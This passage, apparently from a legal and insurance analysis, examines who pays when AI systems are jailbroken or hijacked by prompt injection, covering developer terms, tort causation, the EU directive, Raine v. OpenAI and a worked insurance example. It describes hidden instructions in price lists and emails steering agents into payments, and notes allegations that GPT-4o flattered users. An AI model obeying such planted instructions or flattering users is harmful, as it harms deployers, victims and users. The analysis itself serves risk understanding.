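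The terms also assign most hostile inputs to the deployer. Anthropic defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit. When the wholesaler's agent reads an email with hidden instructions, a stranger wrote the words but the wholesaler's software submitted them. The wholesaler could reply that the model's inability to tell a command from data is the developer's responsibility, but the developer has the better argument on the wording. OpenAI would not need that argument, because a claim about the wholesaler's agent relates to a customer's application.

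A jailbreak by one of the deployer's users breaches the usage policy, so the deployer is responsible for that too. Both companies make the customer responsible for activity under its account, even if a thief uses a stolen password. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that customers are responsible for what its autonomous agents, called "dots", do and buy on their behalf. The terms contain no exception for an agent hijacked by a stranger.

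A jailbreak can remove even a customer's protection against intellectual property claims. OpenAI withdraws this protection if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters or safety features. Suppose a reader jailbreaks a publisher's chatbot into reproducing a novel, and the novelist sues the publisher. OpenAI could argue that an end user had ignored a safety restriction, even though the publisher had switched on every filter OpenAI offered. Anthropic's protection covers only use that complies with its terms, so the result would probably be the same.

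Courts do not enforce all of this as written. Anthropic's terms make no express exception for gross negligence, but California law, which governs them for American customers, limits what a contract can excuse. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot use a damages cap to limit its liability for willful injury. California judges have also been reluctant to read a general promise to cover another party's legal costs as applying when that party was itself actively negligent. The pharmacy chain could rely on this if the patient's lawyers showed that the developer had ignored a known flaw. Larger customers can also negotiate their terms, and a bank that spends tens of millions a year on a model has a good chance of getting a higher cap.

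None of these terms bind a victim who never agreed to them.

### When a crime breaks the chain

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused her harm. Weil and colleagues describe the general American duty as one to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, which rules out many victims of AI attacks. The woman who lost her savings to the fake bank email has a weak claim against the developer, because American courts seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

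A victim with a physical injury faces a different obstacle, because a criminal's act came between the company's conduct and her injury. Courts traditionally treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, which excused the company. The modern American approach, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, makes an exception when the risk of that crime is one of the things that made the company's conduct careless. For example, a night watchman who falls asleep can still be liable for a burglary.

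Two terrorism cases help show when a manufacturer may be liable for an attack that exploits its product. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued the makers of the fertilizer that terrorists had turned into the 1993 bomb, alleging that the makers could have made it harder to detonate. The federal appeals court rejected the claim because the makers had sold an ordinary product that criminals altered for their own purpose. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, families sued the airlines and Boeing, alleging that Boeing's cockpit doors were too weak. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claims against Boeing, because it should have foreseen that intruders might force their way into the cockpit.

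A general-purpose model that helps a thief write a convincing letter looks like the fertilizer, while a model whose safeguard fails against the misuse it was built to stop looks more like the cockpit door. Developers may complain that this punishes them for adding safeguards, since a safeguard is evidence that they foresaw the crime, but leaving safeguards out would hardly protect a developer from liability when its competitors all have them.

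The developer put off fixing a published jailbreak that got its AI system to explain how to sabotage a van's brakes. In July, the police told the developer that two people had used the jailbreak to injure drivers. The driver hurt in August therefore has a strong argument that the crime did not break the chain of causation between the developer's delay and the injury.

In California she would also have to deal with *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a case about a rape in a shopping center. The state's highest court weighed how foreseeable the crime was against the burden of preventing it. It held that a landlord need not hire security guards without a high degree of foreseeability, which a victim can rarely show without similar earlier crimes. The two earlier attacks are similar crimes. The burden is open to argument, since blocking the prompt would also have blocked ordinary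 questions from mechanics, but the developer could have blocked the best-known version at once.

**A new jailbreak.** Suppose instead that the attacker who hurts the first driver invented the jailbreak prompt that morning. The developer could cite *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), in which vandals broke into an empty cinema in Scotland and started a fire that spread to neighboring buildings. Vandals had tried to start fires there before, but nobody had told the owner. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the owner was not liable.

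That case helps the developer less than it seems, because every developer knows that people will try to jailbreak its model, even if it cannot predict the exact prompts. The victim only has to show that this kind of crime was foreseeable. She is more likely to fail to prove that the developer was careless. No filter stops every attempt, so a single failure proves little if the developer tested the model, watched for abuse and acted quickly on reports. If it released the model without any jailbreak testing, the fact that this jailbreak was new is a poor excuse.

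The developer can argue that the model made no difference. If a workshop manual contains the same instructions the model gave, for example, the victim would have to show that the criminal probably wouldn't have found them there.

A victim can prove that the harm was foreseeable without triggering the expected-harm exclusion in the developer's insurance, which usually requires much more than foreseeability.

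Deployers face the same test, though they have less control than developers over the model and more over what it can do. A clinic that knows about prompt injection when it connects a chatbot to its prescribing system can foresee an attack as well as the developer can. Weil and colleagues suggest that courts could also extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. That rule would suit an agent that makes a mistake better than one that is hijacked, because employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, and a hijacked agent is following someone else's instructions. The victim would reply that the agent was still doing its job, such as reading email, when it was hijacked.

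### The European directive

People who suffer physical harm in the European Union will soon be able to claim compensation more easily. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must pass laws implementing it by that date. If a state is late, a claimant cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law consistently with it as far as possible.

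Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under Article 10 she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Courts can presume some of this, for example if the company refuses to disclose evidence, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and she shows that a defect was likely.

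Article 4 of the directive defines "product" to include software, and the recitals (the directive's explanatory introduction) confirm that this covers software used over the internet. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. So it would help a patient who took a doubled dose, but not the wholesaler whose agent paid a fraudster or the woman who lost her savings.

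Three provisions matter most for attacks:

- **Cybersecurity.** Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety.
- **Foreseeable misuse.** The court must also consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, that includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behavior of children.
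- **A third party's contribution.** Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because somebody else's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If the injured person was at fault, however, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in France, and the criminal's hidden instructions cause its chatbot to double a patient's dose. If the chain supplies the chatbot under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer, and the developer may be liable too as the maker of a defective component. The criminal's role does not reduce what either company owes the patient. She must still prove that there was a defect, and a successful attack does not prove one by itself.

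The customer who tricked the chatbot by pretending to write a novel would do much worse, because a court could cut his compensation for his own fault even if it regarded his deception as foreseeable.

The difference between a published and a novel attack also matters under Article 11, which lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This test is stricter than asking what the company itself knew. A wholly new kind of attack might meet it, but a new wording of a familiar jailbreak probably would not. The knowledge that counts includes what people learn while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, and a developer that can update its model keeps control of it. Leaving a published jailbreak unfixed for months would therefore be difficult to defend. The defence may not be available in every country,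 because Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that deny it. They can also pass new ones for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate.

The developer's best argument may be that bad information, not a defective product, harmed the patient. The recitals state that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The European Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A wrong dose given by a chatbot is a similar error.

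The patient could answer that a newspaper only prints advice a person wrote, while the chatbot is software whose function is to produce the answer. Her argument seems better, particularly if an attacker made the software malfunction. It would be weaker if the chatbot had only repeated an error from a medical website.

Timing could also cause disputes. A model launched in October 2026 falls under the old rules, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as placed on the market when it is modified. Developers often change their models, so courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

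Article 15 prevents a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, but it does not change what the companies have agreed between themselves. If the chain compensates the patient and then asks the developer to contribute, the developer will probably rely on its cap.

### Misuse as a defence in the United States

The United States has no equivalent statute, and product liability varies by state. Weil and colleagues summarise it as strict liability for injuries from the foreseeable uses of a defective product, but American courts have not decided whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a teenage user. The parties later settled.

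Many states also require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a jailbreak, that means proving that a better safeguard was available. California is more generous to victims because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

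California also has a demanding test for misuse. The standard jury instruction requires the company to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A developer will find this harder to prove about a jailbreak if its own terms forbid jailbreaking. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which suggests that the company foresaw such attempts.

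*Raine v. OpenAI* is the leading test of the defence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), they allege that OpenAI built features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency".

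OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that its lawyers argued that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, and that the harm resulted from misuse that OpenAI's terms prohibited. OpenAI also relied on the limit on liability in those terms, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

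The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns that it flattered users. OpenAI replied that the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

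The two sides disagree about what happened and what counts as misuse. OpenAI says a user got around a working safeguard, while the family says the safeguard failed in the kind of conversation the product encouraged. If a jury accepts that distressed teenagers commonly disguise what they are asking, the misuse will hardly seem extraordinary, although it might still reduce the damages.

No court appears to have ruled on the defence yet. OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco at the start of December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), so a ruling in one could influence many others.

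*Raine* is an imperfect guide to attacks, because the person accused of misuse was also the person who died. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a closer case. A woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She did not misuse the product, so OpenAI cannot blame her for what he did, but it can still argue that his conduct broke the chain of causation.

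Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, an American jury can divide the blame. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. The jury held the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road, responsible for the rest.

Juries can also assign fault to criminals. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker, 20 per cent to the bar and 5 per cent to the victim. The appeals court upheld that approach, under a state law that makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The bar therefore owed only a fifth of those damages, although the attacker was unlikely to pay his share. Under the European directive, a company liable for a defective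 product could not reduce its liability because an attacker shared the fault.

Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, which are the arguments that matter most after an attack.

### The insurer's right to recover

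An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, a process called subrogation. Attackers rarely have money that insurers can recover, so insurers pursue the customer's suppliers. In 2018, for example, two insurers sued the security company Trustwave for the $30 million they had paid after a breach at Heartland, a payment processor that Trustwave had assessed.

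An insurer that sues in this way gets no better rights than its customer had. Suppose a crime insurer reimburses the wholesaler for the $300,000 that its hijacked agent sent to a fraudster, then sues the developer. The developer can use every defence it had against the wholesaler, including the liability cap of one year's fees, the wholesaler's responsibility for the inputs, and the clause that sends disputes to arbitration. The insurer might be left with little or nothing after paying its lawyers.

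A cap on liability may fail if the supplier was grossly negligent, so insurers have a reason to allege gross negligence. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), burglars had broken into a New York bank, which alleged that its security companies had known for weeks or months that the alarm equipment was malfunctioning. The state's highest court held that this could amount to gross negligence, which would defeat the contractual limits on liability. A developer that left a published jailbreak unfixed all summer could face the same accusation.

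But the same court enforced a clause in which the bank had agreed to look only to its insurance for such losses. This kind of clause, a waiver of subrogation, can succeed where a cap fails because the customer has agreed that its insurer will bear the loss. Many policies allow the insured to sign such a waiver before a loss, but signing one afterwards can put coverage at risk. If the wholesaler accepts $20,000 in credits from the developer after the fraud and releases it from all claims, the insurer can refuse to pay on the ground that the wholesaler gave away the right to recover from the developer.

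Insurers can also avoid the problem by excluding the loss. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at AI model suppliers. Three suppliers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a failure at one could produce many claims at once. But the exclusion would leave a deployer with standard terms only its capped claim against the developer as a source of payment.

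Subrogation works better for insurers on the victim's side. The patient in France never agreed to the developer's terms, and Article 5 of the directive lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights bring the claim. A health insurer that paid for her hospital treatment could therefore sue the developer to recover the cost, free of any cap in the pharmacy chain's contract. The chain's property insurer could not use the directive to recover for a ruined stockroom, because the directive does not cover property used only for business.

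## One attack priced under three sets of facts

Suppose a company buys food on behalf of 400 restaurants. Its AI agent reads suppliers' price lists, places orders and pays invoices. One price list contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them for two days before anyone notices. It pays $6 million into the attacker's accounts and scrambles the restaurants' orders. The company shuts its ordering system for three weeks and loses $14 million of trade. The restaurants, left with no food or with lorryloads they didn't want, claim $20 million from the company. The total loss is $40 million.

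The company has a cyber policy with a $1 million retention and a $25 million limit, which includes a $250,000 sublimit for fraudulent payments. Its errors and omissions policy has a $10 million limit and a $1 million retention, and doesn't cover security breaches. The model's developer has capped its liability at $2 million and, in this example, pays the company the full amount. The company's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) are $20 million.

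### The arithmetic

In **Version A**, the attacker is a criminal gang. The cyber insurer accepts that the hijacking was unauthorised access. Its policy covers the lost trade, the restaurants' claims and $250,000 of the stolen money, or $34.25 million in all. The retention reduces this to $33.25 million, so the insurer pays its full limit of $25 million. The errors and omissions insurer pays nothing, because this was a security breach. The developer pays $2 million, and the company pays the remaining $13 million. The restaurants receive everything they are owed, and the company survives with $7 million.

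In **version B**, the insurer proves that a foreign intelligence service planted the instructions, and the cyber policy excludes all state-backed attacks. Neither insurer pays, so the company must cover $38 million but has only $20 million. The theft and the lost trade use up that $20 million before the restaurants' claims fall due, so the restaurants receive only the developer's $2 million and are left $18 million short.

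But if the exclusion requires significant impairment of a state, it doesn't apply, because three weeks of muddled restaurant orders won't significantly impair a country. The insurer pays $25 million, as it would if a gang had carried out the attack.

**Version C is a jailbreak.** A restaurant manager with a valid account persuades the agent to do the same things, without any hidden text. The cyber insurer says there was no breach, and a court agrees. The errors and omissions policy covers only the restaurants' claims, which come to $19 million after the retention, so it pays its $10 million limit. The company has to cover $28 million itself, and $8 million of the restaurants' claims goes unpaid. If that policy also has an AI exclusion, it pays nothing, and the unpaid amount rises to $18 million.

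| $ million | A: gang | B: state, all state attacks excluded | B: state, impairment required | C: jailbreak | C: jailbreak, with AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cyber policy pays | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors and omissions policy pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Developer pays | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls on the company | 13 | 38 | 13 | 28 | 38 |
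| Company can pay | 13 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| Restaurants go unpaid by | 0 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 18 |

### Which assumptions matter

The retention and the fraud sublimit don't change any of these results. In the gang's attack, the covered loss is so far above the limit that the insurer would still pay $25 million with a retention as high as $9.25 million. The sublimit would matter if the company had bought a $40 million limit. The cyber policy would then pay $33.25 million, and the unpaid $6.75 million would be $5.75 million of stolen money and the $1 million retention.

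A smaller attack would reverse this result. If the agent had only paid out the $6 million, the sublimit would cap the insurer's payment at $250,000, and the company might get nothing. *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent transfers and a $1 million retention. The customer must suffer $1 million of covered loss before the insurer pays any of the $100,000. If only the first $250,000 of the theft counts as covered, the food company never gets past its own retention.

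The restaurants' shortfall depends heavily on how much of the $14 million of lost trade is lost profit. The table counts all of it as wages, rent and other bills that the company had to pay while no money came in. But insurers also count lost profit, and losing it doesn't use up money the company already has. If half of the $14 million was lost profit, the company would have $7 million left for the restaurants, and their shortfall would drop from $18 million to $11 million in the state's attack and from $8 million to $1 million in the jailbreak.

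Other assumptions make the table too optimistic. A failing company rarely sells its assets for their full value, and its bank may have first claim on them. Insurers often deduct the cost of defending lawsuits from the limit, so $2 million of legal fees would increase the restaurants' shortfall in the jailbreak to $10 million. Even in the gang's attack, the company's own losses use up all its net assets before the insurer pays anything, so the restaurants get their money only if the insurer pays reasonably quickly.

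The developer's $2 million is doubtful too, because the standard terms that Anthropic and OpenAI publish would probably make the company responsible for the hidden instructions and the manager's jailbreak, and it might recover nothing. Losing the $2 million would add that amount to the company's share in every column, and to the restaurants' shortfall wherever there is one. The cyber insurer might also claim the $2 million after paying $25 million. In many American states it can't until its customer has been fully compensated, though the policy can change that rule.

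### How realistic the policies are

The $25 million limit is generous. Claims Journal's *Insurance Industry Contributing to Improved Cyber Hygiene in the U.S., Survey Shows* (2024) reports that about 67 per cent of respondents to a 2024 survey of American insurers, agents and brokers said the typical cyber limit was $1 million, and a few mentioned limits of up to $20 million. But Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) describes a facility, run by the broker Marsh, that offers up to $200 million.

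With the typical $1 million limit, the restaurants would be $17 million short after the gang's attack, compared with $18 million after the state's. Proving that the attacker was a criminal therefore makes little difference in a loss this large. Trout notes that a policy's limit for a single claim can also be far below its limit for the year. If the food company's policy paid up to $25 million a year but only $10 million per claim, the restaurants would be $8 million short after the gang's attack, as they are after the jailbreak.

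Marsh's *The quiet crisis in cyber insurance* estimates that 67 per cent of the broker's British clients have limits too low for a one-in-100-year loss. Marsh earns money by selling insurance, but its example is reasonable. A business with £50 million of revenue could use up a £5 million limit in several weeks of disruption.

Losses of $40 million are rare, however. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), which uses claims data from insurers, found that only 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7 per cent) from companies with revenues under $2 billion reached $5 million. Among larger companies the share was 24 per cent. The $14 million of lost trade falls between the average for smaller companies that reported such losses ($1.2 million) and the average for larger ones ($32 million, from only 23 claims). Almost all the data come from ordinary cyber-attacks. In June 2026 Insurance Journal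 reported a study that found AI was making existing threats worse but did not yet appear as a separate cause of cyber claims.

The $1 million retention is high for a company of this size. Over five years, the average retention was $41,000 for the smaller companies in NetDiligence's data and $1.8 million for the large ones. The large-company average reached $3.9 million in 2024.

The $250,000 sublimit is the most typical figure in the example. DeField and colleagues say that sublimits for this kind of fraud are often $250,000 or less, in both cyber and crime policies, and that many standard cyber policies exclude it altogether. Miller's *Social engineering facility*, a London broker's advertisement for extra fraud cover, says the usual maximum is also $250,000. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) found that cyber policies also have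 much lower limits for extortion, and lower still for the ransom itself.

Perry & Perry Builders, a Texas company, recovered $250,000 of an $874,864 loss under such a sublimit. In December 2023 it received an email that seemed to come from its steel supplier, and paid two invoices, less than a minute apart, into a fraudster's account. It sued for a second $250,000, arguing that it had made two payments, but a federal judge ruled against it in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026). The judge said that the number of claims could not depend on the company's "own bookkeeping choices". In any case, an endorsement capped cover for all its cyber-crime losses that year at $250,000.

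If the food company's agent had sent the $6 million in 24 payments of $250,000, the company could make the same argument and still recover nothing. Even if a judge agreed that these were 24 separate claims, the insurer could apply the $1 million retention to each one.

A theft of $6 million is about 35 times the average wire fraud at the smaller companies in NetDiligence's study, which was $171,000 over five years. But one of the study's contributors describes a case in which thieves took $15 million. The food company may recover some of the money if the bank acts quickly. The insurer Coalition recovered an average of $202,000 per incident in 2025, and a recovery of that size would barely change the table. If the food company got back all $6 million, the restaurants' shortfall would drop to $12 million after the state's attack and $2 million after the jailbreak.

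### The evidence each side would want

After the gang's attack, the insurer has little reason to dispute the size of the loss. The covered loss is $8.25 million more than the insurer has to pay, so it would save nothing unless it disproved more than that. It would do better to look for a complete defence. It could argue that the company lied on its application, or that a supplier's email is not unauthorised access, a point on which Leung and colleagues consider cyber policies unclear.

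The insurer would therefore want the application form and the agent's payment settings. DeField and colleagues note that some policies require employees to confirm changes of bank details by a separate call or email. Breaking that condition would normally put only the fraud cover at risk, and losing that cover would not reduce the payout here because the other losses already use up the limit. But if the company had written on its application that staff confirmed every change, and the agent had been paying new accounts without a call, the insurer could try to cancel the whole policy.

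The company would want the original price list with its hidden text, and logs showing that the agent read it and then changed its behavior. To prove its lost sales, it would also need sales records from the same weeks of earlier years, and it would have to subtract orders that customers only postponed.

In the state's attack, if the clause excludes every state-backed attack, the insurer would save $25 million by attributing this one to the state. It would look for a government statement, research by security firms and the developer's records. The food company would want bank records showing that the $6 million reached a known criminal gang. Those records would help its case but wouldn't settle it, because the American government has accused North Korea's hackers of stealing money for the state. Attribution can take months, and the company can't wait that long because its losses have already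 used up its net assets.

The restaurants have $18 million at stake in the same question. If they sued the cyber insurer directly, where the law allows it, the exclusion would generally bind them too. They would also want the company's security tests, to prove that it was careless. If the clause requires significant impairment, the insurer would need evidence of that as well, so attribution is a much smaller risk for the company.

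The jailbreak is the most awkward case for the company, because its two insurers would argue for opposite facts. The cyber insurer would point to the manager's valid login and to logs showing that the agent used only access the company had given it. The errors and omissions insurer would look for signs of a security breach, which its policy doesn't cover. The company would prefer to prove a breach, since it would then receive $25 million rather than $10 million. Its best evidence would be that the agent did things for the manager that his account didn't allow, such as changing other restaurants' orders.

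If the company argues the two claims separately, it could lose both, and the restaurants would then be $18 million short even without an AI exclusion. The company should try to bring both insurers into one case, so that one judge decides whether there was a breach. This may be impossible if one policy requires arbitration. It may also fail if the policies define a breach differently, because the jailbreak could then fall short of the breach that one policy requires and still count as a breach that the other excludes.

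Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. Such a report would be useful in all three versions, but after the jailbreak both insurers would probably read it. If the investigators wrote that the manager "took control" of the agent, that would strengthen the company's claim on its cyber policy and weaken its claim on its errors and omissions policy. The company's lawyers should therefore ask the investigators to record what the manager typed, what the agent did and which permissions it used, and let the judge decide whether that was a breach.

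## Choosing cover for the losses left over

The food company had $35 million of insurance and still had to pay between $13 million and $38 million itself. A company that estimates this shortfall before an attack can try to cover it, usually starting with the wording of its existing policies.

### Changing the wording

The most valuable change is often to the cyber policy's trigger. If the food company's policy had defined unauthorised use to include any input written to make a system act against its owner's instructions, the restaurant manager's jailbreak would have counted as a security breach, and the restaurants would have received everything they were owed. An insurer would probably insist on hostile intent, because otherwise the clause would cover every mistake the system makes in response to an innocent question.

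The definition of fraud also needs rewording. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Deepfakes and Coverage Drift* (2025), a law firm's advice to policyholders, recommends extending "fraudulent instruction" beyond email to audio, video and live messaging. That helps when a fake voice fools an employee, but a company whose AI agent pays invoices should also ask for wording that covers the deception of software.

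For attacks by states, a buyer should ask for a clause with an impairment threshold and protection for computers outside the impaired country. Some insurers go further and don't exclude an operation that affects only the insured, but they may offer such terms selectively because the Lloyd's Market Association expects Lloyd's to ask insurers what underwriting controls they have. An AI developer worried about theft should try to remove the word "copy" from the definition of a cyber operation.

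An attribution clause can name the agencies whose findings count, limit how long the insurer may wait for a finding, and require the insurer to pay for investigators and lost business in the meantime. Naming an agency can commit the insured company to a finding it cannot challenge. For a small firm, the interim payments matter more than naming an agency.

These changes may cost little, but few small companies have the bargaining power to get them. If a large company drafts its own wording, a court may not read ambiguous terms in its favor, as in *Universal Cable*.

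### Policies that name attacks on AI

The town council of Barton-upon-Humber, in England, has published its cyber policy from Coalition (2026), an insurance provider whose policies other insurers back. The council paid £177 plus tax for a £250,000 limit for the year from June 2025. An endorsement extends "security failure" to cover failures that AI causes, including through "prompt injection exploits", if they lead to one of several results, such as corrupted data or unauthorised use of the council's systems.

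That answers most of the argument about whether a hidden instruction counts as a break-in. An insurer could still say that a model that reads and follows an instruction has not suffered a security failure, but the reference to prompt injection would then have little effect. The policy also covers incidents that began before it started, which helps if someone planted poisoned records years ago.

Other parts of the policy cover less. The sublimit for fraudulent transfers is £62,500, a quarter of the main limit. The AI endorsement extends that cover to instructions sent using deepfakes or other AI, but less clearly to fraud against an AI system. The policy excludes bodily injury, so it would not help a pharmacy whose chatbot had doubled a patient's dose.

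The policy also has a war exclusion much like the common Type 3 clause. It applies "notwithstanding any provision to the contrary" in any endorsement, so it overrides the AI endorsement. If a state used prompt injection to cripple Britain's hospitals and also hit the council, the council would lose its cover. But the exclusion uses the older list of verbs, which omits "copy", so it would not apply if a state only stole the council's data.

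In the United States, Coalition's standard policy has similar AI wording, according to its *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026). The policy also covers business lost when an outside AI customer-service tool goes down. Many deployers will find that cover more useful than the reference to prompt injection. Coalition's *Meet the next generation of Active Cyber Insurance* gives a maximum limit of $15 million.

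AXA XL (2024) added data poisoning to its cyber policy through an endorsement for companies developing their own generative models. It covers contamination of the training data, "not just the client's data", which could help a developer whose software collected false pages from a public website. It would not help most deployers, because it does not cover risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*. AXA XL's product sheet, *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, describes data poisoning as "a type of cyber-attack" and makes cover subject to the exclusions in the underlying policy.

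Other sellers base their cover on the AI system's mistakes. Armilla, whose policies Lloyd's underwriters back, covers third-party claims over wrong answers, agents' bad decisions, leaks that involve no breach, and property damage. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives the example of a procurement agent that falls below an agreed accuracy score and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. The food company's restaurants suffered much the same harm, but the page does not state whether the policy would pay if an attacker caused it.

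A joint product with the insurer Chaucer comes closer to an answer. As Armilla (2026) describes it, Chaucer's cyber and technology policy pays first for losses from breaches, while Armilla's policy covers losses from the AI system's behavior "where no cyber event has occurred". Rules agreed in advance divide mixed losses between them. The food company could have lost both its claims after the jailbreak, because one insurer said there was no breach and the other said there was. Agreed rules should prevent that, provided they specify whether a hostile input counts as a cyber event.

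Armilla also limits its payments to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. The food company's agent ran on one model, so if the policy had covered the jailbreak, it would have cut the restaurants' shortfall from $8 million to $3 million. The company would still have borne the stolen $6 million and the lost trade, since the policy mainly covers claims that others make against it.

Munich Re's aiSure product backs a guarantee that an AI supplier gives its customers. If the model falls short of the promised performance, the supplier owes the customer and Munich Re reimburses the supplier. Leung and colleagues suggest that insurers with products like this may come to treat a prompt injection as a performance failure, which would avoid the argument about unauthorised access. They offer this as a hypothesis about the public materials, not a finding about contracts.

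Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers AI vendors and their customers when an agent fails, and bases price and availability on audit results. The audit includes tests for attacks. According to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, the voice AI company ElevenLabs said its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including prompt injection. These tests don't guarantee that the insurance pays for losses from an attack, so a buyer still needs to check that the policy covers them.

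| Seller | Published limit | War and misuse exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL | None given | Those of the underlying cyber policy |
| Coalition | $15 million in the United States | War exclusion in the British policy, which also excludes fraud by senior executives |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A limit for each guarantee, amount not public | Not public |
| Armilla | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | Not stated |
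| AIUC | $50 million, according to Leung and colleagues | Not public |

A gap in the last column doesn't necessarily favour the buyer. The Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks apply to standalone cyber policies, so an AI liability policy may have no such clause, or a stricter one. With an affirmative policy, the insured should also settle in writing beforehand how the parties will decide whether AI caused a loss. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* raises the question of whether the policy defines this or the insurer decides when the claim arrives.

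### Buying back cyber-war cover

Lloyd's lets its insurers cover state attacks in a conventional war only through a separate grant of cover, which several insurers now sell. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* (2026) describes the trend as a test of whether insurers can price a risk they had treated as uninsurable.

Canopius, a Lloyd's insurer, launched its cyber-war policy in April 2026. Canopius' *Cyber War Insurance* describes cover for state-sponsored or state-aligned attacks that either are part of a physical war or cause widespread operational disruption across a country. The policy pays up to $10 million for the same kinds of loss as the customer's ordinary Canopius cyber policy, including claims others make against the customer. Canopius sells it only to customers whose main cyber policy it already leads, and assesses each customer individually.

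That restriction has an advantage for the customer. If separate insurers wrote the two policies, the cyber insurer could say that a state was responsible while the war insurer said that nobody had proved it. With Canopius leading both, one policy should cover a loss that the other excludes, as long as the definitions match. Attribution would still affect the payout: a customer with $25 million of ordinary cover and $10 million of war cover would receive up to $15 million less if investigators proved that the attack was part of a war.

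The product would have paid the food company nothing after the state's attack, which met neither trigger. The company's policy excluded every state-backed attack, however small, so it needed a narrower exclusion. War cover makes more sense for a hospital supplier, a payment processor or a developer with military customers. Even for them, $10 million of cover is small compared with the $1.4 billion Merck claimed after NotPetya.

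### Pools and company-owned insurers

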